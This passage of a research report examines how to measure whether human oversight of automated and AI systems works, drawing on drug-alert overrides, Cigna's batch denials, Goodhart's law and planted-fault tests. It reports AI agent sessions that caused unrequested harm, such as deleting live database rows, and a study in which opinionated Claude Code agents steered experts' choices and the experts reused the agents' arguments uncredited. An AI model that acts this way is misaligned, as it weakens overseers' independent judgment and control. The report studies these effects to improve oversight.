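The company also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Harm is a more direct measure of whether oversight works than clicks are. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they are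 not estimates of how often either mode leads to harm.

### Doctors who override drug warnings

Prescribing software reverses the usual arrangement: the person proposes and the software checks. A doctor enters a prescription, the software warns of a problem, and the doctor either changes the order or overrides the warning. Doctors override a great many of these warnings. Managers often treat a high override rate as a sign of alarm fatigue, which it sometimes is.

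Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, checked whether prescribers were justified in overriding medication warnings. Prescribers overrode 52.6% of 157,483 warnings. The researchers developed criteria for each type of warning, applied them to 600 of the overrides using patients' records, and judged 53% appropriate.

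The average hides an enormous difference between types of warning.

| Warning | Share that prescribers overrode | Share of overrides judged appropriate | Implied share of all warnings wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's recorded allergy | 77.4% | 92% | About 6% |
| Patient's kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | About 69% |

Prescribers overrode the two types of warning at almost the same rate (77.4% and 78.0%), so the two look the same in a log. But they were nearly always right to override the allergy warnings and nearly always wrong to override the kidney warnings. The last column multiplies the override rate by the share of overrides judged inappropriate. The result is a rough estimate because the experts examined a small sample, but sampling error could not plausibly account for such a large difference between the two types.

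A low override rate would not always have been better. An allergy warning can be irrelevant, for example when the patient has already taken the drug without trouble. If prescribers had followed every allergy warning, the override rate for those warnings would have been zero, but treatment would have been worse, because prescribers would have withheld a suitable drug, or at least changed a sound order, in roughly 71% of cases (0.774 × 0.92).

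Experts' judgments of whether an override was appropriate are themselves a proxy for harm, but a second study links the two. Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*, examined 2,448 overrides and judged about 82% appropriate. They counted 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The method could account for some of this gap, because an assessor who considers an override inappropriate may also be more likely to see a potential injury in it.

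Both studies concentrate on overrides. A doctor can also make a mistake by accepting a pointless warning and giving the patient a weaker drug, and a review of overrides alone will never find it. To find it, experts would also have to judge a sample of accepted warnings.

The same problem affects anyone who tracks overrides of an AI system over time. Suppose a reviewer rejects 80% of faulty proposals and 2% of sound ones, and an update to the system cuts the share of faulty proposals from 10% to 5%. The override rate falls from 9.8% to 5.9%. A manager looking at the log could easily conclude that the reviewer had become complacent, although only the system had changed.

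### Reasons borrowed from the machine

Prescribing software often prompts doctors for a reason when they override a warning, and an organisation could ask its reviewers to justify their approvals in the same way. A written reason takes more effort than a click and can be read by an auditor, so it looks like good evidence that the reviewer thought about the case independently.

Anthropic researchers Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin tested how independent such thinking is. The Insider, a Russian-language news outlet, reports that they published the study, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, on 27 October 2026. Fifty analysts with experience in causal inference (working out from data what causes what) used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. They had to recommend whether the farmers' cooperative should expand it. Along the way, they made four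 choices of method, each between two reasonable options, such as measuring productivity by yield per hectare or by yield per unit of cost.

For each choice, a virtual coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, the agent was instructed to argue for its option without distorting the data, and to give way if the evidence went against it.

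The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, the figure would have been about 50%, because the coin flip had nothing to do with the merits. If the analysts simply adopted the agent's option in some choices and decided independently in the rest, they would have had to adopt it in 72% of all choices to reach 86% (0.72 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.86).

The agent also influenced analysts who had already stated a preference. They switched in 60% of cases when it disagreed with them and in only 6% when it agreed.

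Afterwards, the analysts explained their choices in writing, and 77% of them reused the agent's earlier arguments in at least one answer, sometimes nearly word for word. Only 15% explicitly credited the AI. An auditor who read these explanations without the agent's transcript would have seen competent reasoning from experienced people and had little chance of spotting its source.

The analysts' own impressions weren't much help in measuring the agent's influence either. In the final questionnaire, 52% said that the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. According to *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language account of the study on the Ukrainian site Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as it did those who acknowledged its leading role. Analysts who followed the agent closely were about as confident in their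 conclusions as the others.

Following the agent wasn't an error or a sign of bad work, because both options were defensible every time. Adopting a good argument is a normal part of thinking, and *Studio Anthropic*, from the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, points out that being persuaded by a sound argument does not in itself mean giving up intellectual autonomy. The experiment measured independence and could not show whether the analysts would have caught an agent that was wrong. The agents were deliberately opinionated to make their influence measurable, so 86% probably overstates what happens in everyday use.

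The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. TecnoAndroid reports a one-sided p-value of 0.037 before adjustment for participants' characteristics and 0.069 after, which is fairly weak evidence. By that stage, the analysts had numerical results and a threshold to compare them with. But those results depended partly on the earlier choices, so the agent may also have influenced the recommendation indirectly.

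Self-reports can sometimes show which group of people an AI influences more. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on AI investment advice, an exploratory analysis found that the 152 participants with less investment experience moved further towards the AI's advice than the 88 with more, and also reported feeling more influenced. Trust ratings did not match behaviour in the same way, because the more experienced participants rated the AI higher on moral trust but moved less. A company that surveyed its reviewers' trust in an AI to find out who relied on it most could therefore identify the wrong people.

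Confidence can be even more misleading. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro in which 3,132 people saw deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI while answering hard questions. Accuracy fell to about a third of its level without the AI, while confidence in the answers nearly doubled.

Written reasons are therefore good evidence that a reviewer can produce an argument, but much weaker evidence that the reviewer would have objected to a bad proposal. They are more convincing when they include something the machine didn't supply, such as the result of a check the reviewer ran. Herdağdelen and colleagues also suggest asking for the expert's opinion before the agent gives its recommendation. The 60% switch rate suggests that asking first won't prevent the influence, but doing so does record what the expert thought beforehand.

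### Review time and the Cigna claims

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, refused certain claims. A system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, compared each test or treatment with a list of the conditions for which Cigna considered it acceptable. If the patient's condition wasn't on the list, the claim went to a company doctor for refusal. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former employees said Cigna's doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patient's file, and one described signing 50 in ten seconds.

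According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An adult reads roughly four words a second, so 1.2 seconds is enough to read about five words.

An average of 1.2 seconds could include some careful reviews, but not many. If more than 2% of the claims had received a full minute, the average would have exceeded 1.2 seconds. At least 98% of the claims therefore got less than a minute of a doctor's time.

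Review time can also be estimated from workload, without relying on how Cigna timed its staff. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Over 40 eight-hour working days, that leaves less than ten seconds per claim, even if the director did nothing else. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken about 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work.

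Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system existed to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, defended it more frankly, saying that no doctor or nurse reviewed the individual refusals and that the list cheaply identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse.

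Muney's defence deserves some weight. If doctors had carefully decided in advance which tests suit which conditions, a batch of refusals could be mostly correct even though nobody read the files. Review time shows that the doctor's signature on each refusal added almost no independent check, but it can't show whether the refusals were right.

Some refusals based on the list were wrong. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed one patient's vitamin D deficiency, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid. One case isn't enough to estimate an error rate. Counting reversals on appeal wouldn't give a reliable estimate either, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, and the count would miss wrong refusals where patients paid the bill without appealing.

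Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. They argued mainly that their plans promised a decision by a medical director and that a batch signature was not one. Cigna replied that the suits rested on "a fundamental misunderstanding" of PxDx, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Three of the six plaintiffs lost their claims about PxDx because a Cigna medical officer had stated that every PxDx refusal produces its own letter, none of the three had such a letter on file, and they offered no evidence to the contrary. For the other plaintiffs, the judge rejected Cigna's argument that it had discretion to use an algorithm, because the plans required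 a medical director to determine medical necessity, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

According to the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), three plaintiffs could pursue a claim for breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in the members' interest), and two of them could also sue under California's unfair competition law. At that stage, a judge generally must assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish how Cigna's doctors had worked. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of three million people.

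Another Cigna doctor's experience suggests that a few more minutes of review can catch serious errors. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, report that Debby Day kept finding errors in files that nurses had prepared, such as the wrong name or the wrong body part. In one case, a newborn needed an evaluation for epilepsy, but the nurse had listed the mother as the patient. Day corrected the mistake, which almost certainly prevented a refusal. She said her managers told her to work faster.

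Very short review times are useful evidence that a reviewer didn't read all the material. If a decision depends on a 400-word summary, a reviewer needs about 100 seconds to read it, and someone who approves the decision in 15 seconds can't have read it all. But the minimum time depends on the task. A command that would wipe a disk may take two seconds to read and refuse, and a pharmacist may need only one line of a record to see that a dose is wrong.

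No review time is long enough to guarantee that the review was careful. A timer usually records how long a case stayed open, and the reviewer may have spent part of that time on the phone. People can also put effort into the wrong checks, as they often did in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. The analysts who worked with Anthropic's opinionated agents spent a median of 65 minutes on their task, and 86% of the time they still chose the option that a coin flip had assigned to the agent.

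## What happens when a proxy becomes a target

An insurer whose doctors sign refusals in about a second could order them to spend at least two minutes on each claim. The recorded review times would rise at once, whether or not the doctors read the patient's file. A two-minute review would then mostly be evidence that the doctor was complying with the order, whereas a long review had previously been some evidence that the doctor had found something worth reading.

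Goodhart's law describes what happens when a proxy becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The version people usually quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a paraphrase that *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind the collapse: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

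### Four mechanisms

Regressional Goodhart needs no bad behaviour at all. In the simplest model, a proxy M equals the goal G plus random noise. People with very high scores then tend to be both good and lucky, and the luck doesn't last. If G and the noise both follow bell curves, and the noise averages zero, the best guess at someone's true quality is:

expected G = average + r × (M − average)

Here r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. Suppose a company ranks its reviewers by the share of faults they caught last month, and half the variation in their scores is luck. A reviewer who scored 20 percentage points above average is probably only about 10 points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure can avoid this effect. It is the mildest of the four because the top scorers are still better than average.

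Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship between a proxy and a goal holds in the ordinary range but not outside it. On a ward where nurses take between one and ten minutes to respond to an alarm, the quicker ones may well be more attentive. If the manager keeps pressing for faster responses, the average may eventually reach five seconds. Nobody can walk to a bed and examine a patient in five seconds, so times that short come from nurses silencing alarms in the corridor.

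In causal Goodhart, the manager's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. Careful reviewers read more of each file, so they take longer and also catch more faults. A company that notices the correlation might lock the "approve" button for two minutes. This lengthens reviews without changing how much people read. It also makes the log less informative, since careless reviewers now take two minutes as well.

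Adversarial Goodhart involves people with their own goals. If a bonus depends on response time, a reviewer can click sooner without judging any better. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Even without a bonus, a software supplier that knows customers compare products by their override rates can make its system's proposals more persuasive instead of more accurate.

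These mechanisms often operate together, and a manager can't distinguish them using a log of response times. The distinction still matters, because disciplining people who game the bonus would not correct for luck in the rankings or fix a badly designed timer.

### When managers forget the goal

Surrogation is confusing a measure with what it stands for, as when a reviewer mistakes speed for good judgement. A reviewer can game a bonus for speed without making this mistake. Management researchers have studied what makes surrogation more or less likely.

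Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, ran two experiments on how pay affects surrogation among managers. Surrogation was less common when pay depended on several measures of a strategic goal than when it depended on one. They had predicted this from the theory of attribute substitution, which holds that people facing a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. For example, someone asked how well a team oversees a system might instead answer how fast it responds, which can be read off a dashboard. Using several measures probably helps because they sometimes give conflicting results, which reminds people that none of them is the goal.

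In a later paper, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), the same researchers found that managers who had helped select the strategy were less prone to surrogation. Helping to select a strategy may make it easier to remember what its measures are for.

Tying pay to a measure makes surrogation worse, but *Surrogation: The Roles of Measurement and Cognitive Effort* found that the presence of a measure alone was enough to cause it. The paper's evidence supports the theory that treating the measure as the goal takes less mental effort than keeping the two separate. This suggests that removing an incentive may stop gaming but not surrogation. If a company abolishes its bonus for speed, a reviewer who was gaming it has no further reason to rush, but a manager who has come to equate speed with quality may still praise the fastest team.

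All these experiments concern business strategy, so they don't show how strong the effect is among people who supervise machines. There is some reason to expect it among them, because Manheim considers vague goals a key cause of surrogation, and few job descriptions define good oversight more precisely than "monitor the system".

### The four-hour antibiotic rule

The best-measured examples of a time target changing how people look for faults come from medicine, where researchers recorded both the time and something close to the quality of the judgement. These examples don't involve automation.

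Pneumonia can kill quickly, and antibiotics treat the bacterial kind. Today's Hospitalist's *The case for faster treatment for community acquired pneumonia* describes a study of nearly 14,000 US Medicare patients. Among those who had not had antibiotics before reaching hospital, 11.6% of those treated within four hours of arrival died within 30 days of admission, compared with 12.7% of those treated later. If the speed caused the difference, treating about 90 patients sooner would save one life. But the study was observational, and no randomised trial had tested earlier treatment. In 2004, the Medicare agency and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, began publishing the share of each hospital's pneumonia patients who got antibiotics within four hours, rather than the earlier goal of eight.

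Two studies compared patients admitted with a diagnosis of pneumonia before and after the change. *Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia* (Welker, Huston and McCue, 2008) reviewed 548 patients at a Baltimore hospital. *Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics* (Kanwar, Brar and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 518 patients, comparing the first half of 2003 with the first half of 2005.

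| Study | Measure | Before | Under the four-hour target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welker and colleagues | Mean time to first antibiotic | 167 min | 158 min |
| Welker and colleagues | Patients who met the criteria for pneumonia at admission | 45.9% | 33.8% |
| Kanwar and colleagues | Patients given antibiotics within four hours | 53.8% | 65.8% |
| Kanwar and colleagues | Patients whose final diagnosis was pneumonia | 75.9% | 58.9% |

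In Baltimore, the target seems to have bought almost nothing. Doctors were already giving antibiotics after an average of two hours and 47 minutes, and they became only nine minutes faster, while their diagnoses got clearly worse. (The paper's summary puts the decline at 39%, but that is a change in odds. The share of patients who met the criteria fell by about a quarter.)

The hospital that Kanwar and colleagues studied gave antibiotics faster, but mortality didn't change significantly. The number of patients admitted with a pneumonia diagnosis rose from 199 to 319, while the number who actually had pneumonia rose only from about 151 to 188. The rest were initially misdiagnosed, and average antibiotic use per patient also rose.

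The agencies' scoring method did not penalise this kind of error, because a hospital's score covered only patients who left with a diagnosis of pneumonia. If a doctor gave antibiotics early to everyone with a cough, the patients who had pneumonia would count as successes, and those who had heart failure or asthma would not be counted. In a survey of academic emergency departments summarised by NEJM Clinician, 37% of the 90 directors who replied said they had begun giving antibiotics before the chest X-ray results were available.

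In April 2007, the National Quality Forum, which endorses US healthcare measures, withdrew its support for the four-hour version and endorsed a six-hour one. Poyer (2008), in *Change in Composition of the National Inpatient Hospital Quality Pneumonia Measure Set*, says the change was made to address unintended consequences and to match newer clinical guidelines. Federal rules kept the four-hour version in place until the end of 2008.

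The case is less clear-cut than it looks from those two hospitals. *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (2009) examined a national sample of 13,042 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 10% of these visits before public reporting and 11% after, and gave antibiotics in 34% before and 35% after. A nationwide rise like the one Kanwar and colleagues found would have taken diagnoses from 10% to about 16%. The data don't show whether each diagnosis was right, so accuracy could still have fallen, but only if doctors also missed more real cases, offsetting the extra false diagnoses.

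The score did carry useful information about care. Hospitals with better scores also had shorter waits for patients with and without respiratory symptoms. Patients at the top fifth of hospitals saw a doctor after about 38 minutes, compared with more than an hour at the bottom fifth.

Some doctors also defended the target. In *CMS metric may prompt excessive antibiotic use* (O'Reilly, 2008), Mark Metersky, who advised the national pneumonia project, said that when the effort began, some patients were waiting six, eight or ten hours and dying as a result. Overall, the evidence suggests that the target did damage in some hospitals but probably not in most.

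### Seven minutes to inspect a colon

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while checking the lining for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who take longer to withdraw the camera tend to find more polyps, so guidelines recommended a minimum withdrawal time.

At one US centre, managers asked all 42 doctors who performed colonoscopies to spend at least seven minutes withdrawing the scope. *Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time* (2008) followed the results over 23,910 procedures. Among examinations in which the doctor removed nothing, the share with a withdrawal of at least seven minutes rose from 65% to almost 100%. Polyp detection started at 48 polyps per 100 colonoscopies and showed no significant upward trend, either overall or for polyps of any size.

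A manager who saw only the compliance figures would have reported a complete success. The result looks like causal Goodhart. Thorough doctors are slow because they look behind every fold, but a doctor can slow down without looking behind more of them. NEJM Clinician also raises the possibility that long withdrawals are simply a marker of a more thorough examination.

Another possible explanation is that 65% of examinations already met the target, so the policy could change only about a third of them, some perhaps by less than a minute. Even if the extra time had raised the number of polyps found in those examinations by a fifth, the overall figure would have risen only from 48 to about 51 per 100. The study is good evidence that the policy had no large effect, but it doesn't show that time is irrelevant.

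### Counting disengagements in California

Companies testing self-driving cars have faced a similar problem with disengagements, which should become less frequent. For years, California required these companies to report annually how often the automation disengaged, either because it failed or because the test driver had to take over immediately for safety. Readers of the reports compared companies by miles driven per disengagement.

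Miles per disengagement depends heavily on when a company tells its drivers to intervene. In a hypothetical case, two companies each drive an identical car 100,000 miles. Each car gets into 100 situations that worry its driver, and would crash in five of them if the driver didn't intervene. The first company tells its drivers to take over whenever they have any doubt, so they take over 100 times, once every 1,000 miles, and nothing goes wrong. The second tells its drivers to wait until a crash looks likely. They take over only ten times, once every 10,000 miles, but one takeover comes too late and the car crashes. The second company still looks ten times better on miles per disengagement.

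In signal detection terms, the companies' drivers differ in their response threshold. A disengagement count includes both necessary and needless interventions, and both make the company look worse. Rewarding a low count therefore rewards drivers for waiting, and the easiest takeovers to eliminate are the cautious ones, since most of them turn out to have been unnecessary. Companies can also lower the count by testing on easier roads or by deciding afterwards that safety had not required a particular takeover. Manheim quotes a report on measuring autonomous vehicles that asks for measures to be "valid, feasible, reliable, and non-manipulatable", and the disengagement count falls far short of the last requirement.

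California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, which the state's motor vehicle department announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), manufacturers must now report collisions, immobilised vehicles, and system failures that affect the driving task. The details depend on the permit and on whether the vehicle needs a driver. Truck News' *California sets rules for testing, deployment of autonomous trucks* also lists hard braking. According to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*, the rules also expand collision and mileage reporting, and some provisions take effect later than others.

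Most of these events depend less on how cautious a test driver is. A collision counts as one whatever the driver's instructions were. Hard braking is a less reliable measure, because a car sometimes has to brake hard to avoid hitting someone, and a company that wanted a low number could tune its cars to brake more gently than they should.

### Is the proxy to blame?

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth accepts that proxies can be useful when true value is too complicated to measure. He asks under what conditions maximising one makes things worse, rather than concluding that acting on a proxy is always harmful.

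He starts from a mathematical model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. The state of the world consists of several features, such as speed and care. True value depends on all of them, but the proxy covers only some. Resources are limited, and increasing any feature uses more of them. In this model, maximising the proxy drives every feature outside it to its lowest possible level. Suppose the proxy covers speed but not care. If care were above its minimum, people could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase speed, which would raise the proxy further.

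Neth shows that whether this is harmful depends on what he calls balance. Under Minimal Balance, the best achievable state includes more than the minimum of at least one unmeasured feature, so maximising the proxy can't reach that state, though it may still improve on the present. Under the stricter condition, Actual Balance, some unmeasured feature is above its minimum today, and any state in which it fell to the minimum would be worse than today's. If that is true, maximising the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than when they started.

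One of his numerical examples shows how much the starting point matters. Its two features are happiness and beauty, but they could equally be a review team's speed and care. True value is then speed plus care, while the proxy is speed alone. Neither speed nor care can be negative, and the team's resources limit them to 2<sup>speed</sup> + 2<sup>care</sup> ≤ 20.

| Stage | Speed | Care | True value |
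|---|---|---|---|
| A weak team at the start | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| The same team after a moderate push for speed | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| The same team at maximum speed | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The moderate push, which this report adds to Neth's example, uses spare capacity and does not reduce care. The last quarter-point of speed reduces care to zero, but the weak team still ends up slightly better off than it began. A team that started with 3 of each (6 in total) would end at the same total of 4.25 and be much worse off.

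This fits the antibiotic case fairly well. When some patients were waiting up to ten hours, there was a lot to gain from faster treatment. The Baltimore doctors already averaged well under four hours, so further pressure could do little to reduce delays and affected the diagnosis instead.

Neth is still wary of proxies, because he thinks the balance conditions are often plausible and doubts that people can easily tell when a proxy has started to fail. His results also describe only the long run, and his model leaves out strategic behaviour, so it doesn't cover the reviewer who games a bonus. The model adds to Goodhart's law by making the damage depend on how hard people optimise the proxy and how much of the unmeasured quality they have to lose, so a proxy may be fine for someone who doesn't optimise it too hard.

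Colonoscopy provides the best evidence that a timed target can help. *Effect of a time-dependent colonoscopic withdrawal protocol on adenoma detection* (2008) reports on doctors who adopted an eight-minute minimum withdrawal time and specific techniques for careful inspection. The percentage of patients in whom they found any neoplasia (abnormal growth) rose from 23.5% to 34.7%. Because the doctors adopted both changes at once, the techniques may explain more of the improvement than the minimum time does.

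Randomised trials isolate the effect of time better. *Impact of 9-Minute Withdrawal Time on the Adenoma Detection Rate* (2022) assigned 1,027 patients to a withdrawal of six or nine minutes, with a timer to pace the doctor. Doctors found adenomas, the polyps most likely to become cancer, in 27.1% of the six-minute group and 36.6% of the nine-minute group. Finding one more patient with an adenoma took about 32 extra minutes of inspection, spread over ten or eleven patients. The detection rate rose most among less experienced doctors, from 23.5% to 36.8%. The doctors presumably knew each patient's group, which may also have led them to look harder in the longer examinations.

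Another trial, summarised by NEJM Clinician, used a second inspection to find what the first had missed. Four highly skilled doctors missed 48% of adenomas when they had three minutes and 23% when they had six.

These trials are hard to reconcile with the idea that withdrawal time is only a marker of thoroughness. The seven-minute policy probably failed partly because it changed so little, whereas the 2022 trial gave half its patients three more minutes and paced the doctor throughout. Withdrawal has to last long enough for the doctor to look more carefully, and the doctor has to use the time to do so.

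US specialist societies raised their recommended average withdrawal time from six minutes to eight in 2024, partly because of such trials. Schoenfeld (2024), in *Quality Indicators for Colonoscopy*, explains that withdrawal time is a surrogate that is easy to record after each examination, while measuring the outcome that matters, cancer after a colonoscopy, takes large amounts of data or years of follow-up. The societies made the adenoma detection rate, not withdrawal time, a priority measure, and set a target of at least 35%. A doctor who takes eight minutes without searching carefully should therefore still score badly.

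## Planted faults as a direct test of the overseer

Evaluators can use the adenoma detection rate because adenomas are common, so a doctor who examines a few hundred patients should find dozens. An airport can't judge its X-ray screeners this way because almost no passenger carries a bomb, and the airport might never learn of one that a screener missed. Evaluators can avoid both problems by using planted faults, which are known errors placed among real cases to see whether the overseer catches them.

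### How to run the test

Suppose an online shop employs people to check the refunds that an AI agent proposes. A planted-fault test would go like this:

1. The evaluators choose the types of fault, such as refunds at double the price or refunds for goods that nobody returned. Past errors are a good source.
2. They make the faulty proposals look like the agent's usual work and insert them at random among real ones. Staff may know that the shop runs such tests, but not which proposals are planted.
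3. They make sure that a missed fault can do no harm. Here, the payment system blocks every planted refund, whatever the reviewer decides.
4. They record hits and false alarms. To count false alarms, someone has to confirm that the refunds a reviewer rejected were sound, or the evaluators can plant some sound refunds too.
5. They calculate the reviewer's sensitivity, d′, from the two rates.
6. They tell the reviewer which cases were planted and which ones got through.

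A reviewer who rejects 80% of the planted faults and 3% of the sound refunds has a d′ of about 2.7. A colleague who rejects 90% of the faults and 20% of the sound refunds catches more of the faults but has a d′ of only 2.1.

### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airports have planted faults for decades through threat image projection (TIP). The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the image was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag.

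Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these images, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They first examined reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them and not from chance. Chance matters because one screener may happen to get easier images than another. Reliability rises with the number of images, following the Spearman–Brown formula:

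r<sub>k</sub> = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the current reliability and r<sub>k</sub> is the reliability with k times as many images. Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 takes almost four times as many images.

| Reliability | Images needed per screener, first half-year | Images needed per screener, eighth half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

Buser and colleagues consider a reliability of 0.7 enough for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual. The higher standard applies to threat image projection (TIP), because the EU requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold. In the eighth half-year, 82% of the screeners had not seen enough images for their scores to reach 0.8.

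The requirements rose because the screeners' scores bunched near the top as the average hit rate climbed to around 90%. This made the screeners harder to tell apart, even though each person's hit rate had become slightly more precise.

### Smuggling real objects past the checkpoint

A screener who is good at spotting projected guns may be less good at spotting real ones. Buser and colleagues tested this by comparing screeners' TIP scores with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to get real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners found 79% of the items. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the item, which would raise a 79% chance of finding it to about 85%.

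TIP therefore predicts performance with real objects, though an earlier study by other researchers found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another. Hit rates were higher for projected threats than for real ones. An airport can reasonably use TIP to compare large groups of screeners or follow changes over time, but it shouldn't read a TIP score of 90% as a 90% chance of catching a real bomb.

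The best-known covert tests had a far worse result. Undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got banned items through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests, according to CNN's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015). ABC News first reported the figure, and officials confirmed it to CNN. The department's inspector general, John Roth, gave no failure rate in his public testimony, *TSA: Security Gaps* (2015), because the results were classified, but he called them "disappointing and troubling". He said the tests took place at eight airports, whereas CNN had reported dozens.

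If the figure is right, the checkpoints caught 4% of the items. Seventy tests are enough to establish a failure this bad, since a true detection rate much above 12% would very rarely produce only three catches. But the tests measured the whole checkpoint, not just the screeners, and Roth attributed the failures to technology and procedures as well as human error. A screener watching a display can't notice an object that the scanner doesn't register. The European figure of 79% covers only X-ray inspection of bags, so we can learn little about whose screeners are better by comparing the two.

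The difficulty of the tests matters too. Good Morning America reports that John Pistole, then head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), told Congress in 2013 that the agency's own testers were "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. That defence doesn't apply to the 2015 tests, which Roth said were done by auditors without special knowledge or training.

Testing also does little good if nobody acts on the results. The Council on Foreign Relations criticised TSA's senior leaders for not monitoring whether local officials made the fixes that covert tests had shown were needed. In 2014, Roth's office found that checked-baggage screening was no better than in 2009, despite more than $550 million of investment since then.

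### How many planted faults are enough

A perfect score on a short test is weaker evidence than it looks. If a reviewer misses a share m of faults, the chance of catching n in a row is (1 − m)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance of happening:

m = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n

| Planted faults | Upper bound on the miss rate if the reviewer catches all | If the reviewer misses one |
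|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

A reviewer who catches all 30 planted faults could therefore still be missing almost one in ten faults. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 planted faults with no misses, or roughly 470 with one miss.

Testing one reviewer with 300 planted faults, at one per working day, takes more than a year, during which the reviewer may improve, tire of the job or leave. A rougher estimate, to within ten percentage points, needs about 62 faults. Evaluators can plant that many in three months, whereas waiting for them to occur naturally would take about five years.

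A team of 30 reviewers can get through 300 planted faults in two weeks, at ten each. But the result is a team average, which can hide a dangerously poor reviewer. If 29 reviewers catch everything and the last one catches nothing, the team still scores 97%. Ten faults are also too few to show that any of the 29 is excellent, because a reviewer who usually misses a quarter of faults could still catch all ten by chance.

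An employer deciding whether one person may approve risky actions alone needs to test that person with many planted faults. To test whether a new screen layout helps reviewers in general, it is better to give many people a few faults each than to give all the faults to three volunteers. The Claude Code experiment spread the faults as widely as possible, giving each tester one dangerous command.

### Planted errors in AI output

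Medical researchers have begun to test how doctors handle AI advice by planting errors in it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

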